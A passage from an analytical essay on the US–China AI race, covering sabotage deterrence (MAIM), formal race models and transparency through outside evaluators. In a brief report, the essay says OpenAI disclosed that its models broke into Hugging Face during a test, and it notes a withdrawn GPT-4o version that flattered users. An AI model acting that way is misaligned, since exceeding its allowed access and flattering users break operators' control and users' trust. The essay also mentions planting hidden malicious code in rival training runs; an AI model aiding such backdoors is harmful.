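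Delaney suggests a subtler method, in which China inserts hidden malicious code into American training runs or just claims that it has. The United States might then be afraid to use its own models in weapons, which would make a decisive advantage harder to gain. A defender of MAIM, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, suggests that even stealing a model's weights could count as sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two sides.

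In the war games that Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects in secret. Both projects slowed down, but neither stopped. Abecassis acknowledges that this is a small sample, and the players could only guess how well their attacks would work.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a determined state continues its project. That state would have to spend more on protection and might avoid the riskiest methods, such as fully automated research. A delay could also give governments time to negotiate. This is a reasonable case for sabotage as a way to slow a project, but it is much weaker than the original claim that no power would dare bid for dominance.

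### Would the leader believe the threat?

A state with the means to attack might be too afraid to use them. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American nuclear strategy of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on a data centre would be even more dangerous. China's leaders might rather risk the United States building superintelligence than risk a nuclear war, and American leaders might count on that.

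Governments also regard AI training as legitimate business and missile strikes on data centres as acts of war. For MAIM to work, they would have to start seeing some training runs as aggression too. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to happen once officials understand the stakes, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. In their view, a bid for total dominance is the real aggression, and sabotaging it is a form of self-defence.

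In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise the further difficulty that a state has little to lose by ignoring a threat to attack its project, because giving in would also mean losing the project.

Suppose superintelligence would be worth 100 to a state and the project costs 10. If the state loses only that 10 when sabotage succeeds, it will go ahead unless sabotage has more than a 90 per cent chance of succeeding. If the chance is 50 per cent, the attacker would also have to threaten further damage worth more than 80. Abecassis also concludes, without using numbers, that sabotage alone is unlikely to be reliable enough, so rivals would have to threaten wider punishment, which is more likely to lead to war.

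Nuclear deterrence doesn't have this problem, because the punishment is enormous. In a model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a state considers a disarming nuclear strike that costs *I* and works with probability π. If the strike fails, retaliation does damage *D*. The strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

*V** = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

With *I* at 1 and π at 0.9, the prize has to be worth about 12 if *D* is 100, and about 112 if *D* is 1,000. Worse retaliation is thus a stronger deterrent. In the paper's model of an AGI race, the loser cannot retaliate because the winner dominates it completely, and a state cannot reduce the risk of catastrophe by waiting. The expected damage therefore has no effect on the decision to race.

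MAIM is meant to restore a deterrent to racing by punishing the racer before it wins. The punishment has to come early enough, because, as Mazarr notes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could then prevent the attack. A threat meant to slow the leader could therefore persuade it to hurry, or to hide its progress until the last moment.

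### Would holding back bring safety?

Even a state that stopped short of the red line could not be sure that its rival would recognise this. Rehman and colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other's research almost to the point of paranoia. Arnold describes a possible spiral in which each government suspects that the other will attack if it believes a breakthrough is close, so each has a reason to attack first.

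Hendrycks and Khoja think these critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from superintelligence itself. Without agreed rules, they argue, frightened states would still attack, and with less warning. A state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. Talks, agreed limits and gradual steps of escalation would at least give everyone time to think.

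They are right that the danger doesn't depend on anyone adopting MAIM. Of their recommendations, talks and inspections would make a mistaken attack less likely, and most of their critics would welcome both. But preparing for sabotage could make one more likely, because a government that finds foreign code in its data centres cannot know whether it is there as a precaution or as part of an attack that has already begun.

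The sabotaging state would also have to restrain its own AI projects. If China attacked American projects while speeding up its own, Delaney says, the United States would probably escalate. A state that wanted only to avoid domination would have to show that it wasn't using sabotage to win, and its rival would want to inspect its data centres to check.

### Should AI projects be easy or hard to attack?

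MAIM requires AI projects to stay vulnerable. Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should not want the United States to aim for Level 5 security, the highest of RAND's levels. With weaker security, China could monitor American projects and use a cyberattack to stop one, so it would have less reason to fire missiles. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below Level 3, so they are probably vulnerable enough today, though nobody planned it. The same weakness makes their models easier to steal.

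Mazarr recommends the opposite, under the name Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI, and each would hide, disperse and defend its own so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making AI development more resilient. It draws on the Cold War, when the superpowers' rivalry became more stable. A country that knows its missiles will survive a surprise attack does not have to fire them at the first alarm.

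But an AI project that survives an attack can go on to overturn the balance of power, whereas a missile that survives only preserves it. If rivals fear a decisive advantage, a project they can't sabotage will frighten them more than one they can. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy protection, combined with a refusal to negotiate, as confirmation of hostile intent.

Mazarr's proposal therefore makes sense mainly if his forecast is right. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so that no single breakthrough lets one country dominate. Governments that agreed would have little reason to attack anyone's data centres. If they expected an intelligence explosion instead, a promise not to attack would be hard to believe for the same reason as the leader's promise not to use its power.

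A partly protected project might be the most dangerous kind. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI made projects very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, rivals would be left with only missiles. They would lose the milder options, which offer a chance to send a warning without starting a war.

Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher alternative, in which the United States would protect its projects, conceal their progress and commit to massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear red lines. The strategy would keep an American victory possible, so it would also confirm rivals' fears.

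### How likely is it?

Delaney broke the descriptive side of MAIM into three claims and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the ones before it were true:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | about 70% |
| China then delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack | about 60% |
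| The United States then backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying them gives about 25 per cent. This is one person's judgement from December 2025, but splitting it into separate claims helps show where people disagree. Mazarr doubts the first claim because Chinese experts appear to expect a gradual competition in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. The Qiushi essay of November 2026 warned about an intelligence explosion, which suggests that some people in the Communist Party now take the possibility of sudden change more seriously.

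The probability that the first two claims are both true is about 42 per cent. In about two fifths of those cases, by Delaney's estimates, the United States would not back down after a serious attack on its AI projects. The chance of a confrontation between two nuclear powers in which neither gives way is therefore 17 per cent. Such a confrontation could easily end in war, though it would not have to. Burdette and Demelash, who consider war unlikely, would presumably put the figure lower.

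Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might do so again if its rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

In 2025, Abecassis asked why nobody had seen any threats or sabotage beyond export controls. One answer is that neither government yet believed the stakes were high enough. Another is that sabotage could go unseen, because a failed training run looks much the same whether a saboteur or a bug caused it, and a company that found a saboteur might not announce it.

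### Taiwan

A rival could also attack the leader's chip supply. Most of the world's advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

China could hurt American AI by blockading Taiwan or destroying its chip factories, without attacking the United States itself. New chip factories take years to build, so the United States could not quickly replace the lost chip supply.

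The attack would have little effect on the chips already in American data centres. If the United States had planned to triple its compute in a year, it would end the year with a third of what it expected, but still about 16 times as much as China had at the start. A blockade might therefore prevent a lead that grew over many years, but it would probably come too late if an intelligence explosion had already begun on existing chips.

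It would also hurt China, whose companies rely heavily on American-designed chips made in Taiwanese factories. Capturing the factories would not solve the problem, since they need foreign machines, spare parts and software to keep running. American forces might also defend Taiwan, which would lead to the war that China had hoped to avoid by choosing sabotage.

The danger may be greatest while the United States is trying to reduce its dependence on Taiwan. New factories in the United States would make a blockade less effective, so China would lose a way to hold back American AI. The same commitment problem arises here, because the United States could not credibly promise to remain dependent. A Chinese government that expected to need this leverage might be tempted to use it before losing it.

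A war over Taiwan could also start for reasons unrelated to AI. Delaney points out that attacks on American data centres would then seem much less outlandish. The United States and China would already be fighting, and each would have to consider what AI might do for the other's army.

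## Does knowing a rival's position make a race safer?

Knowing more about each other could make both sides safer, because a government that cannot see its rival's progress may sabotage a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. But it could also make the race more dangerous, because a leader that learns its rival is close behind may skip safety work to stay ahead. Researchers use formal models of technology races to try to work out which effect is larger.

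These models assume that safety slows a project down. A developer can test its AI for longer and risk losing the race, or finish sooner and risk a disaster that harms everyone. Researchers use the models to compare how much safety each developer chooses when it knows more or less about its rivals.

### The basic model

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

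A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. The number *e*, called enmity, measures how bad it is for a team if a rival wins safely. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad for it as a disaster.

µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. A team that drops all its precautions gains one point. If µ is 10, one point rarely changes who wins, but if µ is 0.5, one point is more than the largest possible difference in capability.

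Armstrong and colleagues found the Nash equilibrium for three situations, which differ only in what the teams know.

**Unknown capabilities.** Suppose no team knows any team's capability, even its own. "Racing to the Precipice" (2013) described AI research at the time as close to this, because developers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning.

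If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more than losing, because the team gets *s* on average instead of *s*(1 − *e*). The gain is therefore ε*se*/µ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the races the team would have won anyway, which is ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so

*s* = µ/(*en*),

or 1 if that is smaller. The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*.

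**Private capabilities.** Suppose each team knows only its own capability, *x*. A strong team will probably win anyway, so it has less to gain from cutting corners and more to lose from a disaster. If stronger teams always end up with higher scores, a team wins when all the others are weaker, which has probability (*x*/µ)^(*n*−1). Balancing gain and cost as before gives

*se*(*n* − 1) = *x*(1 − *s*′),

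where *s*′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is

*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1),

again with a maximum of 1. Averaging over the winner's possible capabilities gives a disaster risk of 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)*K*) if µ is below *K*, and *K*^*n*/((*n* + 1)µ^*n*) otherwise, where *K* stands for *en* − *e* + 1.

**Public capabilities.** Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the strongest team is ahead of the second by ∆. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by choosing slightly less than *s* − ∆, which gives it a payoff of about *s* − ∆. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). It prefers to let the leader win as long as *s* is no more than ∆/*e*, so the leader chooses

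*s* = ∆/*e*,

or 1 if that is smaller. Averaging over all possible gaps gives a disaster risk of 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)), plus (µ − *e*)^(*n*+1)/(*e*(*n* + 1)µ^*n*) if µ is larger than *e*.

The table applies these formulas to five races.

| Teams | Enmity *e* | µ | Risk if capabilities are unknown | Risk if private | Risk if public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
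| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

### Why more knowledge can be dangerous

With two teams, enmity of 1 and µ at 2, the race is perfectly safe if neither team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each has an even chance of winning, which is enough to keep it from cutting safety to improve its odds. Once teams know their own capability, a weak team has little to lose by cutting safety. Each team then chooses a safety level equal to half its capability, so a team with a capability of 0.5 chooses only 25 per cent. The winner's capability averages 1.33, which gives an average safety level of two thirds and a one-in-three risk of disaster.

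If capabilities are public, even a strong team may cut corners on safety if its lead is small. In this example, the leader's safety equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1, so the leader is completely safe only if it leads by at least one point. This happens in a quarter of races.

All three situations are more dangerous with five teams. If the teams have no information, each wins one race in five, so it has less to lose from a disaster, while cutting corners raises its chances of winning as much as before. In the private case, even a team with the highest possible capability chooses a safety level of only 40 per cent. In the public case, the average gap between the best two teams shrinks from two thirds of a point to one third.

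When enmity and µ are both 0.5, a race is safer if teams know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. Without that knowledge, a team cannot tell whether a rival is close, so even the strongest possible team chooses a safety level of 33 per cent. If capabilities are public, a leader can be safer than that whenever it is more than a sixth of a point ahead, which happens in 44 per cent of races.

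When µ is large, private knowledge is much safer than public knowledge. With private knowledge, only weak teams take risks, so the winner will have taken risks only if every team is weak. With public knowledge, the winner takes risks whenever the second team is close, however strong both are. For two teams, doubling a large µ cuts the risk to a quarter under private knowledge but only roughly halves it under public knowledge. Adding teams lowers the risk under private knowledge, because it becomes less likely that all of them are weak.

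Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning that people would be better off not knowing something. But the race in their model is safest when developers don't know their own capability, and no company can run a research programme that way. The practical choice is between private and public knowledge, and the table shows that either can be safer.

### Races that luck can decide

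In this model the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, so a weaker team sometimes gets there first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck to the model. In their version, two states choose how much safety to give up for performance, and state *i* beats state *j* with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*kᵢ* − *kⱼ*))),

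where *k* is a state's capability minus its safety. The number *m* is decisiveness, or how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A state that is 0.2 points ahead wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 77 per cent if it is 6 and 98 per cent if it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, luck disappears and the results match those of the older model.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because lowering safety does more to improve a state's chance of winning. In an even race, a state that lowers its safety by 0.1 raises its chance from 50 to 55 per cent if decisiveness, *m*, is 2, but to 73 per cent if *m* is 10.

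Decisiveness also affects whether openness makes a race safer. When states learn each other's capabilities, those far apart in capability compete less, while those close together cut corners on safety. In a race that Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness (*m*) was above about 6, and safer when it was lower.

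This happens because the danger comes from different races depending on whether capabilities are public. If they are public, most of it comes from close races, in which a little luck greatly reduces the reward for cutting corners, so both states become more careful. If they are private, much of the danger comes from weak states that gamble, and these states change their behaviour more slowly as luck increases.

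The early history of the atomic bomb shows how decisiveness can change. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries still published important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible, and the United States could forecast how long building one would take. The Manhattan Project was secret, and spending on it reached 0.4 per cent of the American economy by 1944.

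In the model, openness is therefore safer early in a race, when nobody knows which research will pay off, and secrecy is safer near the end. The model is less useful for deciding when to switch. The crossover at 6 applies to one choice of µ and enmity, and nobody knows how to measure *m* for AI. People who expect an intelligence explosion in effect believe that *m* is high, because they think a lead of a few months could be decisive.

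The basic version also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but in AI a laggard's experiments could go wrong too. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this makes both states less careful, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. If capabilities are unknown, enmity is 0.9 and both states affect the risk equally, each chooses 55 per cent as much safety as in the basic version, unless it would choose the maximum anyway.

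### When a laggard deploys unsafe technology

Both models treat the race as a single decision, but Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) models a race between two states that lasts many rounds. Each state can see how much the other knows. In every round, a state can deploy the technology or wait to understand it better. The most powerful version it can build is the most likely both to win and to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy the technology safely.

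A simplified calculation shows when a laggard would take the risk. As in their model, a state gets 0 if it wins, −*e* if it loses and −1 if there is a disaster. Suppose the laggard is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it wins with probability *w*, causes a disaster with probability *d*, and otherwise loses. It is better off deploying if

*e* × *w* > (1 − *e*) × *d*.

Suppose the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. A laggard with a 30 per cent chance of winning deploys if enmity is above 0.4, while one with a 5 per cent chance deploys only if enmity is above 0.8. The most dangerous laggard is therefore one that is close enough to have a real chance and badly wants to stop its rival from winning.

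If such a laggard catches up, the race can become safer. The laggard can now achieve the same performance with technology it understands better, so it has less reason to gamble. This contradicts the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a tie between the top two teams is the most dangerous result when capabilities are public. The results differ because catching up in their model makes a team more capable but doesn't teach it to use its technology more safely.

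Catching up instead increases the danger if enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak. Such a laggard does not deploy a risky technology while it is behind, but may do so once it draws level. Stafford and colleagues therefore warn against any general rule that outsiders should widen or narrow the gap between great powers.

Safety research can also backfire. In one simulation, with enmity at 0.3, the laggard held back if its best technology had a 17 to 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, but raced if the chance was lower. An improvement that cut the risk from 18 to 16 per cent could therefore bring the laggard back into the race and make a disaster more likely overall, though a larger improvement would still help.

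In all three models, lower enmity reduces the risk of disaster or leaves it unchanged, whatever the two sides know about each other.

### The German bomb and the missile gap

In the summer of 1942, physicists met in secret at the University of California, Berkeley, to discuss the atomic bomb. Edward Teller, who was among them, realised that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans and destroy all complex life. The physicists later found errors in his calculations, but Stafford and colleagues write that some worry remained until the first test in July 1945. The United States went ahead partly because it feared that Germany was building a bomb too.

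Germany was much further behind in the race for an atomic bomb than the Americans feared. Albert Einstein, who had warned President Franklin Roosevelt in 1939 that Germany might build one, said after the war that he would have done nothing to help the American project if he had known that Germany would fail.

The formula for public capabilities shows how much a mistake like this can matter. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is a full point ahead. If the leader knows the size of its lead, it chooses complete safety. If it believes its lead is only 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 20 per cent, which raises the risk of disaster from zero to 80 per cent.

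Better intelligence might not have stopped the Manhattan Project, though. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested the bomb two months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who noted that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear Germany would lose. Learning that a rival is far behind may change a government's plans only if it happens before the government has spent years on a project and found other uses for it.

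The United States made a similar mistake about Soviet missiles. Khrushchev declared in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, the Soviet Union had four and the United States had 40. Khrushchev later admitted that he had been bluffing.

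Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing how few missiles it had. That is plausible, but the United States still built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, four years after it discovered that it had overestimated the Soviet force. The case is also an imperfect test of their model, because the main danger was the size of the build-up rather than unsafe technology.

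In other cases, information started a race, or secrecy may have prevented one. The United States knew about the Soviet satellite programme but underestimated it, and President Dwight Eisenhower gave the American programme a low priority. He sped up the American programme after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States put its first satellite into orbit less than four months later. South Africa secretly assembled a nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990. None of its rivals responded by building their own, and Emery-Xu and colleagues think this was because they did not know how far behind they were.

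The examples fit the theory, but the researchers picked them to illustrate it. Cases where secrecy prevented a race are also easy to overlook, because they leave less evidence than races that happened.

### What rivals can see in 2026

Anyone can test a public AI model, and satellites can photograph a data centre under construction. Companies announce large investments and publish some of their research. An analyst in Beijing or Washington can therefore make a reasonable estimate of a rival's resources and released products.

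Facts about a rival's position can give opposite impressions of the race. China is only months behind in tests of public models, but the United States has far more AI compute. A Chinese official who looks at the tests may conclude that the race is close and worth taking risks for, while one who looks at compute may conclude that China cannot win and either give up or look for a way to slow the Americans down.

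Outsiders can also misjudge a developer's position. Kaplan says public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high. A rival that relied on them would have overestimated how much compute it needed to catch up and underestimated Anthropic's research methods.

The speed of a company's releases is hard to interpret too. In the models of the race, a team's place depends on its capability minus its safety. A company that releases a strong AI system early may have better methods, or it may have tested the system less. Its rivals see only the release, so they may cut their own testing to keep up with a company that is better at research.

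The models also assume that each side knows how hostile the other is. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) analyses a game in which the main uncertainty is whether a state that expects to gain a decisive strategic advantage would use it to violate its rival's sovereignty. The rival could not find this out by counting chips or testing AI models.

### Unreleased models

A company's best model before release is the most important thing a rival cannot see. A spy who steals the weights can find out exactly how good the model is, but other outsiders have to wait for clues.

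On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. One was a "pre-release model" more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best public model at the time. The technology site Gizmodo asked how that model was related to the one OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly showing to officials in Washington, but received no reply.

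In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results from an internal version of its next major model, Astra. Finding all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the prices OpenAI charged for Sol. OpenAI released the model to the public as GPT-6 Astra about five weeks later, Axios reported in *AI is changing math* (2026). The same article mentions results from an unreleased research version of Anthropic's Claude.

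OpenAI revealed far more on 6 October, when it posted 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model. They contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. thezvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9 per cent of them.

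Rivals could trust this evidence more than Khrushchev's boast, because mathematicians can check a proof without seeing the model that produced it. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported in November that about 45 per cent of the papers included code that lets a computer check the proof.

But rivals could not learn from the results how OpenAI had trained the model, how much compute it had used, how carefully it had tested the model, or how well the model could do AI research or hacking. A company can choose to publish results only for the subject its model is best at.

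The announcement could therefore affect rivals differently. A company that thought it was level with OpenAI might decide it was too far behind to gain anything by rushing. Another with a similar unreleased model would learn the race was close. OpenAI could not predict the effect without knowing what its rivals were keeping private.

Governments and companies also choose what to reveal based on their own interests, which the models by Armstrong and Emery-Xu leave out. A leader may show its strength to discourage rivals or attract customers and investors, or hide it to avoid provoking rivals. Laggards have reasons to exaggerate their strength, as the Soviet Union did. If companies usually announce their successes, rivals may also wrongly take silence as a sign of weakness.

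A promise to slow down is easier to break when rivals find out late. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) imagine two companies that advance only as fast as safety research does, while each hides its latest model until release. If safety research moves at half the speed of an all-out race and models stay hidden for six months, a company that secretly races can get three months of full-speed progress ahead before its rival notices. If models stay hidden for one month, it can get about two weeks ahead.

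A longer delay therefore makes cheating more attractive, at least when the danger is moderate. If the danger is low enough, neither company will slow down, whatever the delay. If it is high enough, both may slow down even when they can't check on each other. But more transparency isn't always better. In a related model, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) shows that somewhat faster detection can lead a company to wait for its rival to stop first.

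### Letting evaluators look inside

Outside evaluators can examine a secret model without giving it to competitors. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI and how fast it was improving.

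The companies decided which private information METR could publish. In June, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. A rival reading such a report cannot tell whether the company removed something important.

Evaluators gained more independence in the autumn. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

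Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding evaluators in companies to make restraint easier, because this shortens how long a company can hide a sudden change of pace. But evaluators reveal much more about American companies than about Chinese ones. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its assessments of DeepSeek and Qwen models as having no company involvement, whereas METR worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on theirs. Chinese officials can read METR's reports on American companies' internal work, but American officials have no equivalent reports on Chinese companies.

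The reports can also alarm rivals. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up gave competitors a reason to hurry. Competitors who expect many more chances to catch up may just plan better, but those who expect an intelligence explosion within months may decide they no longer have time for safety tests.

An evaluator could try to avoid this by reporting how carefully a company tests its models but not how capable they are. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, though, a leader known to be careful is easier to beat. Suppose the leader is 0.2 points ahead and an evaluator confirms that it has chosen complete safety. A rival that can estimate the gap then knows it can win with a safety level just below 80 per cent.

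## Is racing the rational choice?

A leader that takes time for safety can lose to a less careful rival, unless its lead is longer than the delay. In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues for racing on this basis. He wants the United States to get far enough ahead that it can use part of its lead to work on safety.

### The case for a long lead

Aschenbrenner expects the intelligence explosion to be the most dangerous period, because developers will have to control AI that is quickly becoming smarter than they are. They might need to stop for six months to check that their methods still work, or move a large share of their chips from improving AI to making it safe. A country two years ahead could pause that long and still be well in front, but one with a two-month lead would probably rush through for fear that its rival was doing the same.

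Aschenbrenner also cares about who wins. Dictators have depended on soldiers and police who might refuse orders, and many have lost power in coups or uprisings. Robots that obeyed one person would remove that risk, and AI could check every citizen for signs of disloyalty. He fears that the Chinese Communist Party could use superintelligence to make its rule permanent. He doesn't claim to know which values are right, but he trusts democracies more because they can discover and correct their mistakes.

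Aschenbrenner expects a treaty to fail. He argues that arms control worked in the 1980s because the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. If both had disarmed completely, a country that secretly built a few bombs could have threatened everyone. An agreement to stop short of superintelligence would resemble complete disarmament if a few months' lead were decisive. He would therefore offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win. China would accept limits on dangerous technology in exchange for a share of the peaceful benefits and a US promise not to interfere in its affairs.

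This is a better argument for being ahead than for going fast. A country can also lengthen its lead by guarding its research or limiting its rival's access to chips, and Aschenbrenner's most urgent demand is better security at AI companies. Going faster lengthens the lead only if the rival doesn't speed up in response. The American lead is four to nine months by most tests, so a six-month stop would use up most or all of it. The leading American companies would all have to stop together, because one that paused alone would fall behind its domestic competitors within weeks.

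### The case for a short race

The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in her volume with colleagues, gives a different reason for speed. She thinks the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI, when governments cannot tell what their rivals can do or would tolerate. Similar uncertainty between 1945 and 1962 contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If AGI arrived sooner, that period would be shorter. AGI might then help governments avoid crises by simulating how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions.

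Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, and that governments can follow one another's progress through published tests and the amount of compute in use. On that timetable, faster work could shorten the period of uncertainty by many years. If AGI is likely within a year or two, hurrying could shorten that period only slightly, and would mainly reduce the time for testing. Kreps also acknowledges that openness is a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides may lose out. Her proposal needs a race that is both fast and open, but a fast race gives states more reason to hide their progress.

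Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that speed is the main danger. Companies sometimes used to hold a finished model for many months before releasing it, but by 2025 outside testing lasted only days or weeks. Better procedures might explain part of the change, but Brundage says that if they explained all of it, companies would be catching more flaws before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all let them relax their safeguards if competitors did.

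Companies and countries are hurrying to build advanced AI, but that doesn't show that hurrying is in their interest. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines cities dragging wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The fact that other cities are doing this gives a city no reason to want the biggest horse.

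### RAND's model of the choice

Abraham and colleagues modeled the question as a game between two countries. Each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated pace with less attention to risk. The country that builds AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives *B*, because it can still use the technology once it spreads. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for dangers such as loss of control, new weapons or war.

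Accelerating against a slower rival raises a country's chance of winning by 0.5 − *x*, and winning is worth *A* − *B* more than losing. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*,

and a coordination game if *c* is larger. Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 4 and *x* is 0.3. The left side is then 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The table shows one country's average payoff with *c* just below that threshold and well above it.

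| Choices | Payoff | If *c* = 1 | If *c* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| It accelerates alone | 8.2 − *c* | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 5.8 − *c* | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Both accelerate | 7 − *c* | 6 | 5 |

If *c* is 1, each country gains 0.2 by accelerating while the other holds back, so both accelerate and end up with 6 instead of 7. If *c* is 2, a country no longer gains by accelerating alone, so neither has a reason to break an arrangement in which both hold back, as long as it expects the other to keep to it.

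How confident a country must be that its rival will hold back depends on the cost, *c*. Accelerating is always worth 1.2 in extra chances of winning, but it adds *c* only if the rival would have held back. A country should therefore hold back if the probability that its rival will do so is above 1.2/*c*, which is 60 per cent if *c* is 2 and 10 per cent if *c* is 12.

If a rival accelerates, a country's best reply is to accelerate too, however large *c* is, because it will suffer that cost anyway. This result assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one, which Abraham and colleagues list among the model's limitations. Suppose instead that one racer lowers everyone's payoff by 2 and two racers lower it by 3.5. A country whose rival is racing then gets 3.8 by holding back and 3.5 by joining in, so holding back is the better choice whatever the rival does.

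The threshold also depends on *B*, the value of coming second. If the technology spreads so quickly that *B* rises from 4 to 8, the threshold falls from 1.2 to 0.4. If second place is better than first, because the laggard can copy the leader cheaply, neither country gains anything by accelerating.

### Many rounds instead of one

Countries can change their pace as they go, and they earn money from AI long before AGI arrives. Abraham and colleagues added both features. Each round has a chance *r* of ending without AGI, in which case the countries collect interim returns and play again.

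Suppose first that each country picks a pace and keeps it. When AGI is far off, ordinary profits can then matter more than the prize. If *r* is 0.9, an average of nine rounds pass before the one in which AGI arrives. With *c* at 2, a country that accelerates alone loses 0.8 when AGI comes. But if accelerating also earns it an extra 0.1 a round from better products, it collects an average of 0.9 before then, which outweighs the loss. With *c* at 1, accelerating alone gains it only 0.2 when AGI comes, and earning 0.03 less each round would more than cancel that.

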